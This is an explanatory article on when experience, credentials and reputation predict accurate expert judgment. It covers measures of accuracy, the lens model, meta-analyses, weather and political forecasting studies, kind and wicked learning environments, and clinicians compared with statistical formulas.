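# When experience and credentials predict accurate expert judgment

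## How accuracy, experience and credentials are measured

Expert judgment is a trained person's opinion on a question that no instrument or formula settles outright, such as whether a mole is cancerous or what mark an essay deserves. Psychologists have compared such judgments with the facts since the 1950s. Hospitals, courts and employers mostly choose experts by years of work, degrees, licences and reputation, which are easier to see than accuracy. Whether these are associated with more accurate judgments varies a good deal between professions.

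Suppose two dermatologists hold the same degree and have each worked for twenty years. To learn which of them judges better, someone has to give both the same cases and check their responses against answers established independently of both dermatologists.

### Scoring a judge

In a hypothetical test, Adams and Brown judge photographs of 100 moles. A laboratory has examined tissue from every mole and found 20 cancers. The laboratory result is the gold standard, the independent answer used to check each judgment. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, judgments match it. Adams flags 16 of the 20 cancers and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 harmless moles. Brown flags 12 of the cancers and wrongly flags 4 of the harmless moles. Each judges 88 of the 100 moles correctly.

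Their errors differ, though. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a judge flags, is 80% for Adams and 60% for Brown. Specificity, the share of non-cases that a judge leaves unflagged, is 90% for Adams and 95% for Brown. Whether a patient should prefer Adams or Brown depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. A doctor who flagged no moles would still judge the 80 benign ones correctly but would miss every cancer.

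Consistency is how closely a judge's scores agree when they judge the same item again. If Adams and Brown unknowingly judge 30 of the photographs a second time, and Adams repeats her earlier verdict on 27 and Brown on 21, Adams is more consistent. Consistency alone is little evidence of good judgment, since a doctor who flags nothing is perfectly consistent. That doctor lacks discrimination, which is the extent to which a judge gives different scores to items that differ.

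Discrimination and inconsistency can both be measured without knowing the right answers. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, divided discrimination by inconsistency and tested the ratio on tasks where they knew the right answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads and twelve experienced golfers putted at targets. The ranking by the ratio correlated with the ranking by true accuracy at 0.46 for the sums and 0.68 for the putts, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. So the ratio is informative, but it can't replace an answer key, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

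Inter-rater agreement is how often different judges give the same item the same score. Judges can agree and still all be wrong. If the same teacher taught Adams and Brown that a certain pale kind of skin cancer is harmless, they will agree about every such mole and both be wrong. Weiss and colleagues raise this objection to treating consensus as truth, although in their two tasks the people closest to the group's average answer tended to be the most accurate.

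### Kinds of experience and kinds of credential

Experience can be measured in years, in cases seen, or in cases with known outcomes, and these measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose two doctors, Adams and Brown, have each worked fifty weeks a year for twenty years. Adams examines ten moles a week, or 10,000 in total, and Brown examines one a week, or 1,000 in total. Adams sends suspicious moles to a hospital that never reports the results, so he gets no feedback, which means learning afterwards whether a particular judgment was right. Brown takes his own biopsies and has read 200 laboratory reports, but even his feedback is incomplete because he gets no reports on the moles he left alone. A study that records only years would count the two doctors as equally experienced.

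Credentials differ in whether they require a test. A licence or degree that requires an examination shows at least that the holder once passed it, while a job title, a well-known employer or a good reputation among colleagues may not depend on any test. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge from experience or training that leads to superior, reproducible performance in one domain. They warn against letting peers nominate the experts, because someone can reason fluently and consistently without being accurate, as an astrologer can about the stars. They require reproducible performance because luck affects almost any outcome, especially over a handful of cases.

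### Reading r and d

Most findings in this field are reported using two numbers. One is the correlation, r, which describes how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If years of experience and accuracy follow a bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution, the more experienced of two randomly chosen judges is the more accurate with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That is 53% when r is 0.1, 60% when r is 0.3 and 67% when r is 0.5.

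The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group (the standard deviation). If experienced judges average 74 points on a test, inexperienced judges average 70, and the standard deviation in each group is 8, then d is 0.5. The chance that a random experienced judge scores higher than a random inexperienced one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. That chance is 56% for a d of 0.2, 64% for 0.5, 71% for 0.8 and 76% for 1. Researchers call a d of 0.8 large, but the inexperienced judge would still score higher 29% of the time.

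Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy in *Expert Status and Performance*. They ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would do on factual questions in their field. These ratings correlated with years of experience, with r between 0.49 and 0.84. Everyone then answered five to ten questions, discussed them (in most of the workshops) and answered again. On the final answers, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the six workshops, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that highly rated people came closer to the truth.

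That gives reputation some support, though it is weak. The workshops had between 13 and 25 people, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Five of the six final correlations were negative, which favours reputation, and the average weighted by group size was about −0.18. A correlation of that size would make the better-regarded person more accurate in about 56 of 100 pairs.

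### The lens model

Why might an experienced person judge no better than a beginner? The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s, splits accuracy into parts so that researchers can look for the reason. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), illustrate it with a study of physicians who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would live. The features of a slide are the cues. A researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the patients' actual survival from the cues, and another that predicts the physician's estimates from the same cues. The lens model equation connects the two:

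r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Re is the predictability of the world: how well the best linear formula recovers the truth from these cues.
- Rs is how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's own judgments. Researchers call it consistency, though it also falls when a judge combines cues in a way that no linear formula captures.
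- G is knowledge: the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, which is high when the judge weights the cues much as the world does.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge uses a valid cue that the researcher left out, or combines cues in a valid but non-linear way.

When C is zero, achievement is the product of G, Re and Rs. A judge with G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.75, in an environment with Re = 0.8, achieves 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. If the judge becomes more consistent and Rs rises to 0.95, achievement rises to 0.68. In an environment where Re is 0.3, this more consistent judge achieves only 0.26, and perfect knowledge and consistency would raise that only to 0.3.

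Experience can change what a judge knows and how consistently the judge applies it, but not how well a given set of cues predicts the outcome. Someone who has seen thousands of slides may also notice a feature missing from the researcher's list of cues, and C would reflect this. A C of 0.17 would raise the first judge's accuracy from 0.54 to about 0.61.

### Experts against novices in lens model studies

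Meta-analyses have pooled the results of these studies. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little. Mean achievement was 0.55 in the 2007 version. Experts averaged 0.49, people with some training 0.59 and novices 0.56, but these differences were not statistically significant. Experts scored significantly lower than novices on knowledge (G), 0.68 against 0.83.

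The experts faced less predictable tasks, and their deficit in knowledge disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for predictability and for C. The results therefore don't show that expertise makes people worse. Experts still applied their own rules more consistently, though not by enough to raise their overall accuracy. Their average C was also higher, at 0.17 against 0.03 for novices, which fits with experts picking up things that the linear formulas miss. A formula that applies a judge's weights with perfect consistency achieves G·Re. Such formulas outperformed the novices they copied by 0.11 and the experts by 0.01.

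The word "novice" is also misleading, because many of the novices had no career in the subject but had practised the exact task. In 186 of the 259 tasks, participants practised over repeated blocks of trials, about 100 trials on average, and their scores come from the last block. Only 59 of the 259 tasks were not novice tasks, so at least 127 of the 200 novice tasks included this practice. Practice of this kind raised achievement by 0.18 on average. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome helped most reliably, while Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case improved their performance.

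Kaufmann and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out every study in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. That left 31 studies and 49 tasks. The table gives the average correlation between judgment and truth, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Field | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.36 (6) | 0.63 (3) |
| Education | 0.57 (2) | 0.33 (2) |
| Psychology | 0.10 (4) | 0.26 (10) |
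| Medicine | 0.40 (10) | none |
| Other fields | 0.65 (5) | 0.43 (11) |
| All | 0.37 (27) | 0.40 (26) |

After correction for measurement error, the overall figures are 0.47 for experts and 0.46 for students. The experts' figures are higher in education and in the mixed group of other fields, and lower in business and psychology. The details suggest that the figure for any single field is unreliable on its own.

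The business students' figure of 0.63 comes from three tasks and rises to 0.97 when one low-scoring study is left out. The five expert tasks in "other fields" involved 15 judges altogether, and adjusting for unpublished studies lowered their corrected figure from 0.68 to 0.31. Only one study in the set gave experts and students the same tasks.

The evidence for differences between fields is stronger. In *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009) had already found an average judgment achievement of 0.42 over 43 tasks, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in the mixed group of other professions. A judge's field was a better guide to accuracy in their analysis than status as an expert or student was in the later comparison.

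### Who is missing from the sample

A weak correlation between experience and accuracy can also come from the choice of people. Imagine a profession whose members have anywhere from 0 to 40 years of work, spread evenly, and in which years and accuracy correlate at 0.5. A researcher recruits only people with 20 years or more. This halves the spread of experience, and the correlation shrinks according to the formula

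r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the restricted spread divided by the full spread. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, the researcher observes 0.28. Nothing about the value of experience has changed. This is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people whom something has already selected. Statisticians can run the formula backwards to estimate the full correlation, though hiring researchers dispute how large a correction is justified.

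In two of the workshops on reputation, qualifications had almost no correlation with how highly colleagues rated a person (0.06 and 0.02). Burgman and colleagues explain that everyone there held a relevant postgraduate degree, so having one didn't set anyone apart. Learning that stops early has a similar effect. If people improve for two years and then level off, a comparison of five-year and thirty-year veterans will find no difference, even though all of them are far better than they were in their first week.

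Survivorship, the problem of seeing only those who stayed, can hide or exaggerate the effect of experience. Suppose half of each intake scores 65 and half 75, for an average of 70, and everyone gains 5 points in ten years. If the better half then leaves for management, the remaining veterans average 70, the same as the next intake, and a researcher comparing the two groups will find no benefit from experience. If the weaker half leaves instead, the veterans average 80, and experience appears to add 10 points instead of 5.

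Larrick and Feiler think the popular figure of 10,000 hours of practice reflects survivorship bias, which can make practice look more effective than it is. Researchers arrived at the figure by finding experts and counting the hours they had practiced. People with little talent tend to give up early, so the figure may describe how long a gifted person needs. Some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000 hours. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of people leaving, researchers need scores for the same people early and late in their careers, including those who left.

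## Weather forecasters and political experts

Researchers have scored the predictions of both weather forecasters and political analysts, and the contrast between the two professions helps explain when people learn accurate judgment from their work. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. An analyst who expects a government to fall within five years may wait five years to find out, and colleagues may then disagree about whether a change of prime minister counts.

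### Rain, temperature and hail

Since 1965 the US National Weather Service has attached a probability to its public rain forecasts. Researchers check these probabilities for calibration, which is how closely they match how often it rains. If it rains on 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 30%, she is well calibrated at that level.

Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, ran three experiments in four of the Service's offices. In the first, forecasters gave a temperature range and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. In the second, they gave rain probabilities for single points and for whole areas. The third examined how guidance forecasts affected forecasters' rain probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from experiments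 and everyday forecasts that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, rank weather forecasters among the best calibrated professionals studied, alongside professional bridge players.

This is good evidence that forecasters can learn to judge probabilities, though the guidance may explain some of their accuracy. It does not show whether a forecaster with twenty years in the job is more accurate than one with five.

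Gardner and Tetlock say that weather forecasts lose accuracy three or four days ahead and are no better than a coin flip beyond a week. Forecasters eventually get feedback on a ten-day forecast that is as clear as the feedback on tomorrow's, but they can't learn much from it because today's weather holds so little information about the weather ten days later.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that forecasters also do worse on hail than on routine temperature and rain. This may be partly because hail is rare, which makes errors slower to detect. Suppose a forecaster says 40% when the true chance of rain is 20%. After 16 such forecasts, she expects about six wet days and gets about three, a shortfall of two standard deviations and enough to suspect a mistake. If she says 2% for hail when the true chance is 1%, she needs about 400 forecasts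 before the shortfall is equally large in standard deviations.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, spent almost two decades collecting forecasts from people who comment or advise on politics and economics. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* reports 28,000 predictions from 284 people. Other accounts give a total of 82,361 forecasts, probably because each question required three probabilities.

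In Tetlock's study, as Collins describes it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the typical participant had a doctorate, and the average was 12 years of experience in the field. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored them on calibration and on discrimination, which here means giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't.

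Tetlock's simplest baseline, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, gives each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Exactly one of the three always happens, so the chimp is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because it gives likely and unlikely outcomes the same probability. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimp overall.

Experts were no more accurate if they had more experience, better qualifications or access to classified information, or if they worked in the specialty a question concerned. The finding on degrees is weaker because the experts varied little in education. According to a press account quoted in the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010), 96% had postgraduate training.

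*Ditch the 'Experts'* (CNN Money, 2006) reports that fame was the only background fact that consistently made a difference, with famous experts being less accurate. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* links media prominence with overconfidence. In the book's opening chapter, Tetlock describes an inverse relationship between good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits.

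The experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned than on their background. Tetlock used two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea and speak with great confidence, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and qualify their claims more. Foxes scored better on calibration and discrimination. When an outcome surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Hedgehogs shifted theirs by 19% of the required amount.

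That unwillingness to update helps explain why the experts learned so little from long careers. Tetlock observes that after the invasion of Iraq, supporters who had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction said that the weapons would still turn up, or had gone to Syria, or that overestimating them had been the prudent mistake. Many of the experts in his study also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they had, and an expert who misremembers a forecast can't learn from its outcome.

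The economist Caplan, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, thinks Tetlock made the experts look worse than they are. Tetlock left out "dumb questions", which experts answer easily and random guessing gets badly wrong. For example, random guessing would give a large chance to war breaking out in Scandinavia in the 1990s, and almost any expert would do better. Tetlock also sorted the possible answers into sensible ranges, so random guesses couldn't include an economy growing a millionfold. Caplan's objection weakens the comparison with chance, but it doesn't explain why the more experienced experts did no better than the less experienced ones on the same kinds of question.

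### Tetlock's comparison groups

Kahneman and Klein summarise the study by saying that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock's comparisons were different:

| Forecaster | Accuracy compared with the average expert |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on every outcome (the "chimp") | Slightly worse |
| A rule that predicts more of the same | Slightly better |
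| Formal statistical models | Much better |
| Professionals answering outside their specialty | About the same |
| Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley | Much worse |

The undergraduates were the only lay group, and they did worse than both the experts and random guessing. The claim about newspaper readers probably comes from how Tetlock himself phrased his conclusion. Gardner and Tetlock say that knowledge stops adding much predictive value at about the level of an attentive reader of a publication such as *The Economist*, and that doctorates and professorships add close to nothing beyond that. But as LeCompte notes, the people who matched the specialists were themselves professionals. Tetlock showed that specialists did no better than other highly educated people who follow the news, but he didn't show this for the general public.

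Anyone can match the chimp's score by giving every outcome equal odds, so the undergraduates' lower score reflects misplaced confidence as well as ignorance. The experts may have done better partly because they knew when to hedge.

Kahneman and Klein conclude from the study that long-term political forecasting effectively takes place in a "zero-validity" environment, where nothing observable now predicts the outcome. But the statistical models in the table beat every group of people, so past data must have held some usable information about at least some of Tetlock's questions. "Low validity" is a better label, and it also matches Kahneman and Klein's point that formulas beat people where signals are weak because formulas use them consistently.

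### Firefighters, nurses and the feeling of confidence

Kahneman is known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying people who decide well under pressure. They wrote their paper to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern that supplies the answer.

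Recognition of this kind requires an environment with valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Cues can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, better bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them can lose.

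Klein's best-known evidence comes from fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. The commanders usually considered only one option, though Klein and two colleagues had expected them to choose between two. A commander would recognise the kind of fire in front of him, and a plausible action would come to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If he saw no flaw, he gave the order, and if he saw one, he tried to fix it. He went on to the next most plausible option only if he couldn't fix the first. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It depends on years of experience, because a commander without a stock of remembered fires would have no good first option to test.

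Another study looked at nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it, but the researchers drew out a list of signs by asking about specific cases. Some of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the list became the basis of a training programme. In lens-model terms, these nurses were using valid cues that a researcher's formula would have left out.

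The evidence from both studies has gaps. Blood tests gave researchers a reliable check on the nurses' judgments, but Kahneman and Klein don't report how many healthy babies the nurses wrongly suspected. Kahneman and Klein also acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by colleagues' opinions and past success rather than test scores. Reputation was a weak guide to accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. Firefighters may be better able to judge one another, since they can see how far a fire spread before a captain stopped it.

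Experts can't fill these gaps by reporting how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make a person very sure. The experts Klein studied seem less prone to this illusion. Weather forecasters and engineers usually decline to judge matters outside their field, and both work with standard methods and clear feedback.

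### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the term "wicked" for environments where people tend to learn the wrong lesson because feedback is missing, late or misleading, unlike the prompt, complete and accurate feedback in a "kind" environment.

Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of those he picked did fall ill, because he had infected them. His feedback was good by most measures, since it came soon and concerned the patients he had judged, but it misled him because his examination was causing the outcome he predicted. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

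Missing feedback can also hide a lack of skill. A college admissions officer might have 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom would graduate if admitted. If the officer picks 200 at random, about 180 of them will graduate. That 90% success rate looks like skill, but the officer never finds out that about 720 of the 800 rejected applicants would have graduated too.

Hogarth later revised the idea with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer. Their version compares the setting where people learn with the setting where they later judge. An environment is kind when the two settings match closely and wicked when they don't. The admissions officer's environment is wicked because the officer learns only from admitted students but has to judge all applicants.

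As a rule of thumb, experience should help with a new task to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones and the same cues still point to the same outcomes. A firefighter who has learned from many house fires can expect the next one to follow familiar patterns. A burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its steel frame may not follow them, however long the firefighter has served. Kahneman and Klein use it as an example of a fire whose behavior firefighters had no opportunity to learn.

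### Skilled at some tasks and not others

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many professions and sorted them by how well their experienced members performed. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| Performance of experienced members | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
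| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. He found that the good performers had predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback, and material that did not change while they examined it, such as a soil sample. Stock prices, by contrast, move as traders react to one another.

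Kahneman and Klein call skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks "fractionated expertise", and they think most expertise is like this. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will prosper but have no idea whether its shares are cheap, because the price already reflects what investors know about the company. Clients have trouble seeing the limits of such skill, and so do the professionals themselves, because they use much the same knowledge for both judgments.

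If they are right, a job title is too broad a measure of expertise. But LeCompte reports a partial exception in Tetlock's study, where people who forecast well in their own field also forecast well outside it. Habits such as hedging and changing one's mind may therefore carry over more easily than knowledge of a subject.

### Classing an environment in advance

The theory is useful only if someone can tell a kind environment from a wicked one before scoring the experts. Shanteau instead sorted professions by performance and then looked for what the good ones shared. Kahneman and Klein reason similarly about politics. They admit that the outcome of Tetlock's study wasn't obvious when he began, and they infer from the experts' failure that the environment must be unpredictable. Using that unpredictability to explain the failure would be circular.

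An observer can do some of this classification in advance by finding out whether professionals learn the outcomes of their judgments, how soon, and for which cases. The observer can also check whether a judgment affects its own outcome, which would have exposed the typhoid physician. It is harder to check whether valid cues exist. One method is to fit a formula to past cases and test it on new ones. If the formula predicts well, valid cues exist, regardless of how accurate the experts have been. Poor predictions are weaker evidence that there are none, because the formula may omit valid cues. A formula built from the published signs of infection, for example, would have missed some of what the neonatal nurses saw.

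Kahneman and Klein, who proposed the theory, can disagree about how it applies to a case. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that major strategic decisions such as mergers aren't made in high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence and would trust intuition less when a problem is close to unique.

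Kahneman and Klein say that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet often gave too much weight to players' looks and overlooked important facts about them. Meeting the theory's two conditions therefore doesn't guarantee skill. The theory is more useful for identifying work where experience won't help than for predicting where it will.

Political forecasting is also more learnable than Tetlock's first study suggested. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a later tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. These results suggest that part of the earlier failure came from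 how the experts worked, but they don't show that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, because the events could all be scored within two years.

Researchers can run such tests only where someone records forecasts and outcomes. Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that this seldom happens in national security because important events are rare, officials rarely state how uncertain they are, and the judgments that matter most are often secret. Weather forecasters didn't always publish probabilities either, and some resisted when the Weather Service introduced the practice in 1965.

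## Clinical psychologists compared with statistical formulas

Shanteau lists clinical psychologists among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly. Much of the evidence comes from other psychologists, who compared clinicians' predictions with formulas decades before Tetlock did the same for political experts.

### The same file for a clinician and a formula

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of 200 patients will return within a year of going home. A clinician reads each patient's file, weighs the diagnosis, test scores and length of illness, and answers yes or no. A formula takes the same facts, multiplies each by a fixed weight calculated from earlier patients, and adds the results. A year later, a researcher checks both sets of predictions against the hospital's records. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this kind of comparison famous in *Clinical Versus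 Statistical Prediction* (1954).

Meehl found about 20 such studies, and in every one the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians, even though many of the formulas could have been better. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) recounts that the predictions went beyond mental illness and included professors' ratings of new PhDs, predicted from admission test scores, grades and letters of recommendation.

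"Clinical" and "statistical" (or "actuarial") refer to how facts are combined, so a formula can use a clinician's impressions as inputs. In one early study, a formula used the kind of vague ratings that psychiatric staff made every day, yet predicted outcomes much better than the staff did. The staff had an advantage, because the outcome ratings were probably not fully independent of their predictions.

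Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and clearly worse in 6–16%, depending on the analysis, with no clear winner in about half. Meehl summarised the results a little more favourably to formulas, writing in his 1996 preface (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*) that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician.

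In Grove's analysis, formulas outperformed experienced and inexperienced judges by about the same margin. If experience made clinicians much more accurate, the gap should have been smaller for experienced clinicians. This evidence is indirect, though, because experienced and inexperienced judges in different studies had different tasks.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years and calculated 92 effect sizes. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of them, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage varied with what people were predicting, the type of formula and how much information was available to each.

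### Goldberg's models of clinicians

A formula like Meehl's needs past cases with known outcomes, which many clinicians lack. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested whether a formula built without any outcomes could improve on a clinician. He used data that Meehl had collected from 861 patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. All the patients had taken the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that produces a profile of scores on separate scales. The institutions had diagnosed about half of them as psychotic and the rest as neurotic.

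The study had four steps:

1. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, with varying amounts of experience and training, saw each patient's MMPI profile and rated it on an 11-point scale from least to most psychotic.
2. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that found the weights on the 11 MMPI scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The regression used no information about the diagnoses.
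3. He used these weights to calculate a new rating for every patient. This was the "model" of the psychologist.
4. He correlated the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses, did the same for the model's ratings, and compared the two correlations.

The models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 25 of 29 cases. The table shows the correlations for all 861 patients. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a random psychotic patient gets a higher rating than a random neurotic patient, assuming ratings in each group follow a bell curve.

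| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear formula for these patients | 0.46 | 77% |
| Simple formula using five scales | 0.44 | 76% |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 | 75% |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 | 73% |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 | 70% |
| Model of that average | 0.33 | 69% |
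| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 | 68% |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 | 66% |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 | 58% |

The simple formula adds three of the scales and subtracts two others, and it beat all 29 psychologists. Meehl had expected a formula to beat student clinicians, who would weight the scales badly and vary from day to day, but he thought skilled clinicians would beat the formula by reading the scores as a pattern.

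Replacing a typical psychologist with a model gained much less, about 2 more correct pairs in 100. When Goldberg built the models from half the patients and tested them on the other half, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of comparisons. Models built from only about 86 patients were more accurate in 72%.

### Why a copy can beat the original

A regression model built only from a clinician's own ratings can be more accurate than the clinician. Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only lower accuracy. The regression averages them out over hundreds of ratings and keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores.

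The lens model shows how much this is worth. A model achieves G·Re, so its advantage over the clinician is

G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The first term is what the clinician loses by departing from a linear rule, and the second is what the clinician gains from valid judgment that the rule misses. The typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08, and Re was 0.46. The first term is therefore about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, and the model's advantage is roughly 0.03. The psychologists saw something useful in the profiles that a linear formula couldn't capture, but they gained slightly less from it than they lost through inconsistency.

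Goldberg didn't show psychologists the same profile twice, which would have measured their inconsistency directly, and Rs is only a rough measure of it. Averaging the ratings provides more evidence. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, compared with 0.28 for a typical individual. Some of that gain could come from cancelling out each person's peculiar weights. But averaging the 29 models, which have the same weights and no random error, raised accuracy only from 0.31 to 0.33. Most of the gain from averaging people therefore probably came from removing their random errors and odd readings of particular profiles. After averaging had removed these, replacing the psychologists with their models didn't improve accuracy further.

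A 1961 laboratory experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, provides a cleaner example. People learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The experimenters had set the right answers using a complicated rule that depended on how these features combined. After training with feedback, one person's judgments correlated with the right answers at 0.84. A simple linear model of those judgments reached 0.89, even though the true rule wasn't linear.

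Some of Goldberg's results fit the explanation less well. Psychologists whose ratings were easier to reproduce with a formula were no more accurate than the others, so inconsistency doesn't explain why some were more accurate than others. Goldberg also labels three of the seven patient groups "uncontaminated", presumably because the people who made the diagnoses there hadn't used the MMPI. Weighted by group size, the psychologists averaged 0.18 in those groups and their models 0.16. The models were more accurate in two of the groups and the psychologists in the largest.

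Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, suggested another reason for the models' success. He found that linear models with random weights also beat real judges, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. A model may therefore need the clinician only to identify which scores are bad signs. If so, Goldberg's models are weaker evidence that clinicians weigh those scores skilfully. Inconsistency could still explain why the clinicians lost, because even a formula with random weights always gives the same profile the same score.

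Lens model studies in other fields have found that replacing judges with statistical models of their own judgments improves accuracy only slightly on average, and the gain varies a lot. Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger gain after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data gained almost nothing from such models, perhaps because experience reduces the inconsistency that gave Goldberg's models their advantage.

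### Experienced and inexperienced clinicians

To measure the value of experience, researchers have to compare clinicians with one another, because a formula can beat experienced clinicians even if experience has taught them a great deal. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009) made this comparison in a second paper from *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combining 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians made judgments about matters such as diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and personality.

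More experienced clinicians were more accurate, with a d of 0.12. At that effect size, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 53% of the time. If clinicians' scores on a 100-case test had a standard deviation of 8, the more experienced group would average about one more correct case. Researchers later repeated the analysis with studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, and found a d of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). The more experienced clinician would then be more accurate about 54% or 55% of the time (interval 51% to 57%).

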